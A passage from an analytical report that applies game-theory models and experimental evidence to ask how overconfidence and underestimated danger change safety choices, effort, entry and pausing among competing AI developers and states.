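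The effect of lead optimism depends more on the distribution of capability. If capability follows a bell curve, with the spread chosen so that the risk with correct beliefs is still 50 percent, lead optimism of 0.1 lowers the risk to 38 percent instead of 34 percent.

If two teams settle on the same safety level, lead optimism never makes that level lower than it would be under correct beliefs, whatever the distribution of capabilities. Two teams whose capabilities come from the same distribution are never more likely to be a given distance apart than to be level. A team that imagines it is ahead therefore never expects to gain more from haste than a team that thinks it is level, and it thinks its chance of winning is at least as good.

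With three or more teams, a sufficient condition is that the distribution of capability is log-concave, which means that the logarithm of its density curve never bends upwards. The uniform, normal and exponential distributions all have this property. Three known results together show that L then rises with b:

- Bagnoli and Bergstrom (2004), in *Log-concave Probability and its Applications*, prove that if a density is log-concave, so is the curve that gives the probability of falling below each value.
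- Zou (2025), in *Log-concave functions and transformations thereof*, shows that multiplying log-concave functions gives another log-concave function, so the capability of a team's best rival has a log-concave density too.
- *Log-concavity and strong log-concavity* (2014) proves that adding independent log-concave quantities preserves the property. It therefore also holds for the gap between a team and its best rival.

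The result can fail if a few teams are far more capable than the rest. Suppose there are five teams with an enmity of 1, and each team's capability is at least 1 and exceeds any higher level x with probability 1/x². With correct beliefs, the disaster risk is about 10 percent. If every team overrates its own capability by 0.1, the risk rises to more than 15 percent. Most teams expect the best rival to be far ahead, and the imagined extra capability makes that rival look easier to catch. Their estimated chance of winning rises by only 12 percent, but the increase in that chance they expect from cutting safety rises by 20 percent.

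Emery-Xu and colleagues say that assuming a uniform distribution loses little generality in their two-state model. The assumption also loses little generality for the direction of lead optimism in a two-team race, but not in a race among several AI developers if one or two may be far more capable than the others.

### A rival with correct beliefs

The formula also assumes that every team has the same biases. The next table shows what happens when one team is optimistic and its only rival has correct beliefs. Enmity is still 1, and the rival knows about the optimist's bias. The payoffs shown are true averages, not the payoffs the optimist expects.

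| Optimist's bias | Optimist's safety | Rival's safety | Optimist's payoff | Rival's payoff | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Lead optimism (b = 0.1) | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 42% |
| Safety optimism (m = 0.8) | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 59% |

The rival can exploit a lead optimist by taking slightly fewer precautions than the optimist does, and it wins 54 percent of the time. But the rival also takes more precautions than it would against an unbiased team, because a careful opponent is easier to beat without skipping precautions. The optimist benefits from the rival's extra caution, so both teams do better than if neither were biased.

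Berman and Heller (2020), in *Naive Analytics Equilibrium*, find the same pattern in price competition. Two firms sell similar products, and one of them underestimates how many customers it will lose by charging more, so it sets a higher price. Its competitor responds by raising its own price. Profits rise from 277 each to 287 for the mistaken firm and 351 for its competitor. Heller and Winter (2020), in *Biased-Belief Equilibrium*, explain how such mistakes can help the person who makes them. A wrong belief can work as a commitment, because others can count on the person to act on it and adjust their own behaviour. This works only if others can detect the belief. A lead optimist would get no extra caution from a rival that thought it was unbiased.

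Safety optimism, where one team underestimates the danger, hurts both teams, and it hurts the team with correct beliefs more. The optimist wins 58 percent of the time because it chooses a lower safety level. Its rival also lowers its safety level, from 0.50 to 0.46, since too much caution would leave it little chance of winning.

The rival's incentive to correct the optimist depends on which mistake the optimist makes. Convincing a safety optimist of the true danger would raise the rival's payoff from 0.19 to 0.25, but convincing a lead optimist that it isn't ahead would lower that payoff from 0.30 to 0.25. A well-informed developer therefore has a reason to share evidence of danger with its rivals, but not evidence that they are behind. In reality, safety research may reveal how capable its authors are, which would make them less willing to share it.

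### A single choice, and the experimental evidence

Each team in the model chooses its safety level once. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach the equilibrium gradually, with each cutting safety a little in response to the others. But in a longer race, a lead optimist might see a rival's system overtake its own, and it could then lose its extra caution just as the race becomes close.

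A longer race can also change whether optimism makes the race safer or more dangerous. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, two states choose in each period whether to deploy a technology or wait until they understand it better. If they are moderately hostile, the trailing state uses a risky version of the technology only if it catches up. If they are very hostile and the gap is small, the trailing state cuts corners, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. A state that wrongly believed it had caught up would therefore probably make a moderately hostile race more dangerous and a very hostile one safer.

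Lead optimism can still help when states have only two levels of safety to choose from. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, each state either pauses or races with a 15 percent risk of disaster. Under some assumptions about how bad a disaster would be, the leading state pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the other state races to catch up. If both states believed they were ahead, both would pause.

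The best available experiment gives some support to the idea that a lead makes people more careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, pairs of people repeatedly chose between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves also paid more immediately but increased the player's own risk of a setback at the end. Among the 338 people analysed, when both players had just made safe moves, the one further ahead was less likely to switch to an unsafe move.

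This evidence is weak. The researchers looked for the effect only after their planned tests had found nothing, and it was statistically significant only when they took each player's first move into account (p = 0.048, versus 0.113 otherwise). They found no such caution in leaders who had just made an unsafe move themselves. The players also knew their true positions, so the experiment tested the effect of a real lead, not an imagined one.

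The same experiment gives little support for the effect of safety optimism. Groups faced a maximum setback risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The model predicts that people who face less danger will take fewer precautions, but the 60 percent group made unsafe moves about as often as the 90 percent group. The experiment is not a close test of the model, since a setback hurt only the player who took the risk, while a disaster in the model hurts everyone. Still, it suggests that people may respond less to the size of a danger than the formula implies. If AI developers are similar, the increase from 50 to 75 percent overstates the harm that safety optimism would do, and persuading developers that the danger is greater would also change their behaviour less.

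## Overconfidence, effort and entry in contests

In the one-shot race, developers choose only how much safety to give up. Real developers also decide how much money, computing power and staff to put into winning, and whether to compete at all. Economists study these decisions with contests, which are games where effort raises the chance of winning a prize but does not guarantee it.

The most common version is the Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, who published it in 1980. It works like a raffle. Each contestant buys as many tickets as it likes, and one ticket wins. If a contestant spends a and its rivals together spend A, its chance of winning is a/(a + A). Nobody gets their money back, so with a prize worth V the contestant's average payoff is

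V × a/(a + A) − a.

When n equal contestants with correct beliefs compete for a prize of value V, each spends (n − 1)V/n². Two contestants spend 0.25V each, and five spend 0.16V each. Total spending rises with the number of contestants but stays below V.

### Effort when everyone is overconfident

Santos-Pinto and Sekeris add a confidence factor k, the number by which a contestant overstates the effect of its own effort. A company with k = 2 thinks each unit of its effort counts twice. If its effort is a and its rivals' total effort is A, it puts its chance of winning at ka/(ka + A). It knows the value of the prize, the cost of effort and how much its rivals will spend, so its only mistake is a form of lead optimism.

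One more unit of effort raises that estimate by kA/(ka + A)². The company keeps adding effort until this gain, multiplied by V, has fallen to 1, which is what the unit costs. If all n companies have the same k, they all spend the same amount, so A is (n − 1)a. Substituting this gives

a = k(n − 1)V/(k + n − 1)².

| Contestants | Effort each, k = 1 | Effort each, k = 2 | Effort each, k = 4 | Total effort, k = 2 |
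|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25V | 0.22V | 0.16V | 0.44V |
| 3 | 0.22V | 0.25V | 0.22V | 0.75V |
| 5 | 0.16V | 0.22V | 0.25V | 1.11V |
| 10 | 0.09V | 0.15V | 0.21V | 1.49V |

The same bias makes two rivals work less and five rivals work more. Rewriting the formula shows why. Let W be the chance of winning that each company gives itself, k/(k + n − 1). Effort is then W(1 − W)V, which is highest when W is one half, that is, when k equals n − 1.

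Companies work hardest in a race that looks even, because a company that thinks it is a long shot or has almost won gets little from extra effort. Two unbiased rivals already see an even race, so any overconfidence makes the race look more settled and reduces their effort. With five unbiased rivals, each sees a 20 percent chance of winning, so overconfidence can increase effort by making those odds look closer to even.

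With five companies, total effort exceeds the prize V once the overconfidence parameter k passes about 1.53, where each company puts its chance of winning at 28 percent instead of the true 20 percent. With ten companies, a k of about 1.14 is enough. At k = 2, each of five companies expects an average profit of 0.11V but loses 0.02V on average. With two or three companies, total effort never exceeds the prize, because no company spends more than a quarter of it.

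If AI races resemble Tullock contests, overconfidence should reduce effort in a race between two states and usually increase it in a race among several labs. With n labs, overconfidence increases effort as long as each lab puts its own chance of winning below 1 − 1/n. Overconfidence would make three labs work less than unbiased labs only if each put its chance above two thirds, and five labs only if each put it above 80 percent.

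The prediction for two states is less robust than the other, because it depends on how effort turns into victory. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2024), in *How Confidence Heterogeneity Shapes Effort and Performance in Tournaments and Contests*, compare the Tullock contest with a Lazear-Rosen tournament, in which each player's output is its ability times its effort plus some luck, and the higher output wins. Overconfidence can raise both players' efforts in the tournament, but never in a Tullock contest between equals. In both games, an overconfident player thinks that its work is more productive, which encourages effort, and that it is ahead, which discourages effort. In the two-player Tullock contest, these effects almost cancel when the bias is small, and the discouragement is stronger when it is larger. In the tournament, luck can outweigh a small imagined lead, so the encouragement is stronger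 when the bias is small.

The experimental evidence is indirect. People in laboratory contests usually spend more than the equilibrium predicts, and groups sometimes spend more than the prize is worth. Overconfidence could explain this in larger groups. But people also overspend in two-player contests, where in this model overconfidence reduces spending, so the overspending there must have another cause, which may also be present in larger groups. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris leave to future research an experiment that varies both confidence and the number of players.

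### When only some contestants are overconfident

Suppose one of three labs has k = 2 and the other two are unbiased. The overconfident lab spends 0.25V and each of the others spends 0.22V, so it wins 36 percent of the time. Its true average payoff is 0.116V, slightly more than the 0.111V it would get if it were unbiased, because its rivals, expecting it to spend heavily, spend slightly less themselves. Each rival's average payoff falls to 0.101V.

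With n contestants, where n is at least three, overconfident contestants work harder than unbiased ones if k is below (n − 1)², and less hard if k is above it. This threshold is 4 with three contestants and 16 with five. With only two evenly matched contestants, an overconfident one never works harder than an unbiased rival. For example, if its k is 2, it spends 0.23V and the rival spends 0.25V.

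Overconfident contestants can also drive out unbiased ones. Once the overconfident contestants together spend more than V, an unbiased newcomer's first unit of effort would return less than it costs, so the newcomer does best to spend nothing. Five overconfident labs keep unbiased labs out in this way when their k is between about 1.5 and 10.5. At higher values, they put in so little effort that an unbiased lab would again gain by competing.

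A lagging lab that believes it is level with the leaders is a different case. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris study low-ability contestants who think they are as able as their unbiased rivals. These contestants work harder than they would if they knew the truth, but they still work less hard than their rivals and are always less likely to win.

### The form of the mistake

Overconfidence can also be a mistake about cost. *Overconfidence can improve an agent's relative and absolute performance in contests* (Ludwig, Wichardt and Wickhorst, 2011) studies a contestant who underestimates the cost of its own effort and faces an unbiased rival. The overconfident contestant exerts more effort, which discourages the rival, who exerts less. If the overconfident contestant sees only 80 percent of its true cost, its effort in an evenly matched Tullock contest rises from 0.25V to 0.31V, and it wins 56 percent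 of the time. A contestant with k = 2 in the same position would win 48 percent of the time.

A lab might also mistakenly believe it has a fixed head start, as if it had already done work that its rivals have not. The table shows how each mistake affects a Tullock contest when every lab makes it.

| What every lab believes | Effort each, two labs | Effort each, five labs |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 0.25V | 0.16V |
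| Its effort counts for a third more than it does | 0.24V | 0.19V |
| It has a head start worth 0.05V of effort | 0.20V | 0.14V |
| Its effort costs 20 percent less than it does | 0.31V | 0.20V |

The imagined head start always reduces effort, the cost mistake always increases it, and the effect of k depends on the number of labs. With the imagined head start, there is also an equilibrium in which no lab makes any effort because each thinks it has already won. The table shows the equilibrium with the most effort. In the five-lab race, the labs in the second and third rows both put their chance of winning at about 25 percent, yet one group works harder than unbiased labs and the other less hard. To find out whether optimism raises or lowers AI developers' effort, a survey would therefore have to ask why they expect to win as well as how likely they think it is.

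Santos-Pinto and Sekeris defend their own version by arguing that entrepreneurs and political leaders usually understand the stakes and the effort required but overrate their prospects. That may be right for a lobbying campaign, but it is less convincing for AI, where nobody knows how much work the goal will take and a lab could easily underestimate it.

### Who decides to compete

So far the number of contestants has been fixed. Suppose instead that companies can stay out and earn a safe return elsewhere. In Santos-Pinto and Sekeris's model, more overconfidence always brings in more entrants, even when it makes the contest more expensive for those who enter.

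In the Tullock contest with linear costs, a company expects a payoff of W²V, where W is the chance of winning it gives itself. Companies keep entering until this payoff falls to what they could earn elsewhere, so W ends up the same whatever the bias. Since W equals k/(k + n − 1), the number of rivals each entrant faces, n − 1, must grow in proportion to k. If the safe return is 0.04V, five unbiased companies enter, each with a 20 percent chance of winning and each spending 0.16V. With k = 2, nine enter, and each still thinks its chance is 20 percent and still spends 0.16V. Overconfidence therefore raises total effort from 0.80V to 1.44V purely by adding companies. Each of the nine expects to earn 0.04V but loses about 0.05V on average.

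*Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (Camerer and Lovallo, 1999) reports the classic experiment on whether overconfidence leads too many people to enter a contest. In each round, 12 to 16 people decided at the same time whether to enter a market with room for two, four, six or eight of them. Anyone who stayed out kept $10. The best-ranked entrants, up to the market's capacity, shared $50, and every other entrant lost $10. In 12 rounds the ranking was random, and in another 12 it depended on skill at puzzles or a trivia quiz. Players learned their ranks only at the end, so they could not revise their opinion of their own skill between rounds. Comparing the two sets of rounds separates overconfidence from a taste for gambling, since someone who enters for the gamble should enter equally often in both.

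Entrants together earned an average of $16.87 per round when the ranking was random and lost an average of $1.56 when it depended on skill. Each entrant beyond the market's capacity reduces the total by $10, so this gap corresponds to nearly two extra entrants per round. Players also predicted how many people would enter. Their predictions indicated that they expected the average entrant to do badly but thought they would do better, so they had not simply underestimated the number of entrants.

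The effect was largest among people who had volunteered after reading that their earnings would depend on their knowledge of sports and current events. Their group profit fell from $13.96 in random rounds to a loss of $13.13 in skill rounds, compared with a fall from $19.79 to $10.83 among people recruited without that information. The volunteers seem to have forgotten that the others had also volunteered because they thought they were good at quizzes. Camerer and Lovallo call this reference group neglect. It differs from overlooking how much competitors are investing, since a lab could predict its rivals' budgets perfectly and still forget that the people who started those labs also did so because they think highly of their own abilities.

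The finding has not replicated well. Six of the eight original sessions included only men. Danková and Servátka (2019), in *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, repeated the experiment with 59 men and 59 women. Average group profit was $29.27 in random rounds and $26.15 in skill rounds, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.193). The gap was no larger among people who had volunteered for a test of skill. They also found no effect in a second experiment, which used an addition task instead of a quiz. They conclude that the original result does not hold for mixed groups. But including women can't be the whole explanation for the first experiment's result, because they found no significant sign that the switch from luck to skill affected men's entry more than women's.

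How hard the task looks may matter more. According to the online chapter *Overconfidence*, Moore and colleagues found in 2007 that too many people entered markets that looked easy and too few entered markets that looked hard. This fits the pattern Moore and Healy found with easy and hard quizzes. For AI, these findings suggest that overconfident entry is most likely once others' success has made powerful systems look easy to build.

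Companies may also enter a losing race with correct beliefs. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them, provided that there are enough firms. An article from the University of Chicago Harris School of Public Policy explains that the firms may as well take part and hope to win. A crowded AI race is therefore weak evidence of overconfidence. Competition also does not always produce too much entry. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms may hold back from deploying AI to learn from their rivals' experiments. Overconfidence could then offset some of the delay.

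### When effort comes out of safety

Effort in a Tullock contest is anything costly that improves the odds of winning. In an AI race, it is mostly computing power and skilled researchers. The Tullock model doesn't include the risk of a disaster, so it can't be used to determine whether more effort is dangerous. The danger depends partly on what the lab would otherwise have done with the resources.

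The worst case is a fixed budget that a lab can spend only on speed or safety, as in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, because every extra unit spent on speed takes a unit away from safety. Suppose each lab has 0.30V and spends on safety whatever it does not spend on winning. Raising k from 1 to 2 then cuts each lab's safety spending from 0.14V to 0.08V in a race of five, but raises it from 0.05V to 0.08V in a race of two. The International AI Safety Report (2026) describes the same trade-off in milder terms, warning that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind those that put speed first.

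Labs can also speed up by taking resources from their customers. Gan points out that the same chips are used to serve customers, make models more capable and make them safer. In Gan's model the share for safety is fixed at 5 percent, so a lab that speeds up takes all the extra chips from serving customers. The danger still rises, because safety research takes time and a faster lab knows less about safety when it reaches each dangerous stage. Speeding up with money from new investors would have a similar effect, since the lab would have the same safety budget but fewer months to use it.

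A race becomes more dangerous as more labs enter. Using numbers taken partly from a published scenario, Gan finds that two labs with correct beliefs put 11 percent of their computing power into capability research and face a 53 percent chance of catastrophe. Three labs put in 50 percent and face a 75 percent chance, and four put in 95 percent and face an 81 percent chance. These figures depend heavily on the scenario, but they illustrate how overconfidence could add to the danger by drawing in another lab, even if all the labs then judged their chances correctly.

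As in the one-shot race, the risk of a shared disaster also gives confident labs a reason to slow down that is absent from a Tullock contest. In Gan's model, a lab that is a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55 percent chance of the main prize. If all three labs are in fact level, Gan's formulas imply that arriving a month earlier raises a lab's expected payoff by 2.5 percent, because its odds improve. A lab that wrongly believes it is a year ahead estimates this gain at only 2.1 percent, so it is less willing to accept danger for the sake of speed. With five labs, the same mistake raises the perceived gain from 2.25 to about 2.5 percent. A moderately overconfident lab would therefore work harder in a Tullock contest with either three or five labs, but in Gan's race it would slow down with three labs and speed up with five.

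## Underestimated danger in races that unfold over time

Contestants in a Tullock contest, like teams in the one-shot race, decide only once. Real developers can reassess their rivals and the danger every month and decide whether to continue. If they underestimate the danger, they will stop later than they otherwise would, and the danger usually grows in the meantime.

### How far two firms go before they stop

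In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Fudenberg and Koh begin *Racing to Ruin* with that remark and ask why such a pause is hard to arrange. In their model, two firms improve their technology at the same steady speed until each chooses to stop, and a firm that stops can't start again. A firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. The more advanced of the two technologies determines the hazard rate, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Once both firms have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from what they have built.

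Suppose first that each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and that both have correct beliefs. To find the furthest point the firms can reach, Fudenberg and Koh imagine a firm that, when deciding whether to stop, mistakenly assumes its rival will stay where it is. This firm overestimates the profit from continuing, because a real rival would advance too, so it stops only when the danger outweighs even the inflated profit.

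The real firms never go past the imaginary firm's stopping point. If both are still active when they reach it and one stops, the other sees this and now really does have a frozen rival, so it wants to stop too. Each firm therefore knows that stopping will make the other stop, and it prefers that to racing on.

In one version of the model, the firms share a market. A firm's potential revenue grows at rate β as its technology improves, and γ measures how strongly its market share depends on being ahead. When the firms are level, a small step forward raises a firm's profit at the rate β + γ/2. If the hazard starts at h0 and grows at rate g, it reaches that level, and the imaginary firm stops, at

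T = (1/g) ln[(β + γ/2)/h0].

With β = 0.3, γ = 1, g = 0.4 and h0 = 0.2, the ceiling is 3.5 units of time and the floor is 1.9. The floor is how far a firm would go if its rival had never left the start, and at least one firm always gets that far. The firms can end up anywhere between the floor and the ceiling, but in the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh calculate, where one firm is expected to stop first, both stop together at the ceiling.

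### What optimism does to the ceiling

The extension to optimistic beliefs is this report's own calculation. Both firms perceive only a share m of the hazard, and each knows that the other makes the same mistake. They act as if the hazard started at m × h0, so the ceiling rises by ln(1/m)/g. The true chance of a disaster by time T is

1 − exp[−(h0/g)(e^(gT) − 1)].

For lead optimism, suppose that each firm thinks its product competes for customers as well as one that is a full unit more advanced.

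| Firms' beliefs | Ceiling | True chance of disaster at the ceiling | Chance the firms perceive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.5 | 78% | 78% |
| Lead optimism only | 2.6 | 60% | 60% |
| Safety optimism only (m = 0.5) | 5.2 | 97% | 83% |
| Both | 4.3 | 90% | 69% |

These figures are not forecasts. Even firms with correct beliefs accept a 78 percent chance of disaster in this example, because their profits grow quickly and they would lose only those profits in a disaster.

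The two kinds of optimism have opposite effects, as they did in the one-shot race. A firm that thinks it already has most of the market sees less to gain from another step, so it stops sooner. The imaginary firm instead overestimates the lead it would gain by continuing, so it stops later. As in the one-shot race, the safety optimists also end up thinking their race is more dangerous than firms with correct beliefs would think their own race was.

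Safety optimism does less harm when the hazard grows quickly, because even optimistic firms soon find the danger too high. It does the most harm when the hazard doesn't grow at all. With a constant hazard of 1 and the same β and γ, firms with correct beliefs stop immediately. Firms that believe the hazard is half its true size never have a reason to stop, so a disaster becomes certain.

One optimistic firm is enough to make a race more dangerous. Suppose a firm with correct beliefs stops at 3.5, but its rival believes the hazard is half its true size. The rival continues alone to about 4.4, by which time the true chance of a disaster is 91 percent. The careful firm can no longer count on its rival to stop too.

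These results differ from Tan's, where the size of a shared disaster does not affect when players deploy. Here a firm can remove the danger by stopping if its rival stops too, so its estimate of the danger matters a great deal.

But stopping may not remove the danger. Fudenberg and Koh also sketch a case in which the hazard stays at the level it has reached. The imaginary firm then stops only when β + γ/2 is no more than the hazard's rate of increase divided by r + h, where h is the current hazard and r is the rate at which firms discount future profits. In the example, β + γ/2 is 0.8 and the quotient can never exceed 0.4, so the firm never stops and there is no ceiling, even with correct beliefs.

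The effect depends on how firms underestimate the danger. Firms that see only a fixed share of it still tend to go too far, while firms that underestimate it by a fixed amount at every stage would tend to stop too soon, because they think they have more future profit to protect.

### Late news and distrust

The ceiling depends on firms learning immediately when a rival stops. Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where the news arrives after a random delay. The firm that stops first then falls behind, while its rival, unaware that it has stopped, keeps raising the danger for both. If the average delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and a disaster is certain. With shorter delays, both firms eventually stop, but each would rather stop second, so they may overshoot the ceiling while they wait for each other. The overshoot becomes negligible as the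 delay shrinks.

Fudenberg and Koh work out an example with a constant hazard h. A firm's profit grows at rate a with its own progress and shrinks at rate d with its rival's. Racing forever is an equilibrium if the average delay is longer than

(h − a + d)/(ra).

With their values of h = 1, a = 0.5, d = 0.25 and r = 0.1, the limit is 15 units of time. It falls to 11 if both firms perceive only 80 percent of the hazard, and to 7 if they perceive 60 percent. Firms that underestimate the hazard therefore need faster news to be sure of stopping. If they perceive less than half of it, faster news would not help, because neither firm would want to stop even if it knew the other had.

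Even a firm that isn't an optimist may doubt that its rival is rational, as the level-1 Birch did. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm might be a "crazy type" that never stops and find three zones of trust. The boundaries below are for the same example with an average delay of 2 units.

| Trust | Chance each firm gives its rival of being rational | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Below 9% | Nobody ever stops |
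| Medium | 9% to 17% | Either rational firms stop at once or nobody ever stops |
| High | Above 17% | Two rational firms will probably stop, and more surely as trust rises |

In the high zone, a firm is willing to stop first and gamble that its rival will follow. If each firm thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its rival is rational, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most about 4 percent.

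The boundaries are low because the hazard is so severe that even a small chance of ending the race is worth taking. If both firms estimate the hazard at only 80 percent of its true level, continuing to race seems less bad to them, and the boundaries rise to 17 and 24 percent. Two firms that give each other a 13 percent chance of being rational could stop immediately if they knew the true hazard, but as safety optimists they race until a disaster occurs.

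Faster news about whether a rival has stopped can also keep firms from stopping. When trust is about 8 percent, firms can agree to stop at the same moment if the average delay in this news is longer than about 2.3 units of time. With shorter delays, each firm is tempted to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped, and the agreement fails. Stopping becomes possible again only when the delay is below about 0.6 units, because a firm that stops first is then exposed only very briefly.

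### When firms can slow down and speed up again

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two AI firms that can pause and later resume development. Each firm chooses a speed from 0 to 1 and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, advances at a fixed speed v between 0 and 1. Once the leading firm passes the threshold, both firms face a hazard that lasts, even if they pause, until the threshold catches up with the leader.

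They compare two ways of behaving. Racing means always going at full speed. Under pacing, the firm that is ahead slows down to let its rival catch up, if that is worthwhile, and the two then advance together at the speed of the safety threshold. Which of these can be an equilibrium depends on the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing as costly to the firms as the real one does. With a and d defined as before:

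- Only racing is an equilibrium if the effective hazard is below (1 − v)(a − d). A firm can always guarantee itself the payoff from racing, and here that payoff is better than pacing.
- Both are equilibria if it lies between that value and (1 − v)a. Each firm would prefer pacing, but it can't get there alone, because slowing down against a rival that always races just gives away its lead.
- Only pacing is an equilibrium if it is above (1 − v)a. The danger is then so great that a firm gains from slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

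Underestimating the hazard moves firms down this list towards racing. The table shows how quickly this happens in one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, with a = 2, d = 1, v = 0.5 and r = 3, if the true hazard above the threshold is a constant 1.2. The boundaries are then 0.5 and 1. The table applies their formulas to two firms that underestimate the hazard by the same amount and each know the other's estimate. The last column concerns secrecy.

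| Share of the hazard perceived (m) | Perceived hazard | Equilibria if capabilities are public | Longest secrecy that still allows pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | Pacing only | No limit |
| 0.75 | 0.9 | Racing and pacing | 0.61 |
| 0.6 | 0.72 | Racing and pacing | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.48 | Racing only | None |

Firms that moderately underestimate the danger may race, but need not, and the outcome depends largely on what they expect of each other. A large underestimate rules out pacing. In this model, pacing along the threshold carries no danger, while racing forever is certain to end in disaster.

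The last column comes from a version of the model in which a firm's newest systems stay hidden for a fixed time before release, so a firm that breaks an understanding to pace can build a lead before its rival finds out. Two firms that see 75 percent of the hazard can keep pacing with up to 0.61 units of secrecy, but firms that see 60 percent can do so with only about a third as much. Any secrecy also makes racing an equilibrium again, even when the firms see the full danger. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the hidden period by letting an outside evaluator track their internal systems.

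Optimism about the speed of safety research, v, has the opposite effect from optimism about the hazard. Faster safety research lowers both boundaries because firms that pace can then advance more quickly. A firm that overestimates v is therefore more willing to pace, even though it also thinks the future is safer than it is. "Safety optimism", as measured by m, covers only the mistake about the hazard.

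A mistake about the hazard can also do damage that later knowledge doesn't undo. In the example, two evenly matched firms that learn the true hazard will pause for safety to catch up only if they are less than 0.09 units above the threshold. Beyond that, they race on because waiting would leave them worse off. Firms that start at the threshold and race at full speed pass this point after about 0.19 units of time, and by then they have run a 20 percent chance of disaster.

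### A laggard that thinks it is close

In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms know their positions in the race. *Safety Not Guaranteed* helps show what a trailing state might do if it thought it had nearly caught up. While the two states in that model wait to deploy, they gain knowledge of the technology by chance, one level at a time. A state with more knowledge can deploy an equally powerful version more safely. The reason to wait is that the technology is perfectly safe at the third and highest level.

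A state that is behind will gamble if it badly wants to avoid losing and its weaker version has a reasonable chance of working. Suppose, for simplicity, that it will certainly lose if it waits, and that one attempt gives it a 30 percent chance of winning and a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. Winning is worth 0, losing −e and a disaster −1, where e is the state's enmity. The attempt is worthwhile if 0.3e is greater than 0.2(1 − e), which is true when e is above 0.4. If safety optimism leads the state to put the chance of disaster at only 10 percent, it will gamble once e is above 0.25, so less hostile states will gamble too.

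Underestimating the danger can also change the behaviour of both states at once. In one of the paper's numerical examples, with enmity at 0.3, there is an equilibrium in which neither state uses the most powerful version available before mastering the technology, provided that version carries a risk above about 20 percent per attempt. If the risk is below about 17 percent, the only equilibrium is to use it at every stage. States that face a risk of 25 percent but believe it is 15 percent would therefore use it at every stage instead of waiting until they had mastered the technology.

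Suppose the laggard wrongly believes it knows as much as the leader. In a moderately hostile race, a laggard that knew it was behind would wait, but two states with equal knowledge would each deploy a cautious version. The mistaken laggard therefore deploys what it thinks is a cautious version. In the example, it thinks the risk is 5 percent per attempt, but the true risk is the full 25 percent because the laggard lacks the knowledge that would make this version safer.

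In a very hostile race, the shared risk falls when a lagging state really catches up, because the state has learned to deploy the same version more safely. A state that mistakenly believes it has caught up hasn't learned this, and it would have deployed its weak version anyway, so its mistake leaves the risk unchanged.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* describes an exception to the pattern in which optimism about their lead makes developers more careful. In its model, the same knowledge makes a technology more powerful and easier to control, so a state that overrates its knowledge overestimates both its lead and its safety. AI developers may be in a similar position if they take their skill at building powerful systems as evidence that they can control them.

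### Optimism and rivalry in Gan's calibration

None of these models measures time in months or years. Gan attempts to calibrate a model for three labs, covering the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In this calibration, racing labs get through the period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If one rule set the same pace for all three labs to maximise their joint payoff, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6 percent.

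Gan takes the racing figures, 18 months and 75 percent, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then adjusts the reward for arriving early until labs with correct beliefs choose that speed. The 69 months and the 6 percent are results of the model, and they depend on safety knowledge building up steadily and making later systems less dangerous. If the labs learned nothing from safety research, slowing down would only expose them to the danger for longer.

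In Gan's model, a lab in the race keeps delaying as long as each extra month reduces cumulative hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.25 points is enough, because the rule takes into account the danger to every lab and no lab loses its place by waiting.

The labs in Gan's model have correct beliefs, but the published figures allow a rough calculation of what would happen if they were optimistic. If the labs saw only a third of the hazard when they set their common rule, the period would still last 55 months and the true chance of catastrophe would be 12 percent. If they raced while seeing three quarters of the hazard or less, they would put as much computing power as they could into capability research, finish in under 15 months and face an 81 percent chance of catastrophe. Optimism raises the risk in both cases, but rivalry raises it far more in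 this calibration. One lab can't solve the problem alone, because if it adopts the pace of the common rule while its rivals respond as they like, the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 57 percent.

The comparison understates the importance of optimism because Gan's method attributes all of the labs' haste to rational causes. We can't tell from speed alone whether labs are chasing a large prize or overlooking a large danger. If real labs see only half the hazard and still choose the speed in the scenario, the reward for arriving early must be less than half as strong as Gan estimates. Showing these labs the true hazard would then lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to just under 50, by Gan's figures for a weaker contest.

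Other limitations affect the size of the results. Each lab picks one research share and keeps it for the whole period, so it can't slow down as the danger approaches, even though three quarters of the hazard comes in the last three months of a full-speed race. The labs' decisions don't take customer revenue into account. If Gan starts from a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75, the common rule lowers it to 4 percent, a much smaller gain. If the starting chance is below about 12 percent, or the period is shorter than about 13 months, no reward for arriving early can make the assumed speed an equilibrium for labs with correct beliefs.

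## Overreaction to news about the race

In the races modeled so far, an optimistic developer stayed equally optimistic throughout. Real developers keep getting news, such as a successful training run, a rival's release of a better system, or a safety test that finds a problem. If a developer reacts too strongly to each event, its errors will change in size and direction during the race. Economists model this with diagnostic expectations, in which people overweight outcomes that recent news has made more likely.

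### From a mental shortcut to a formula

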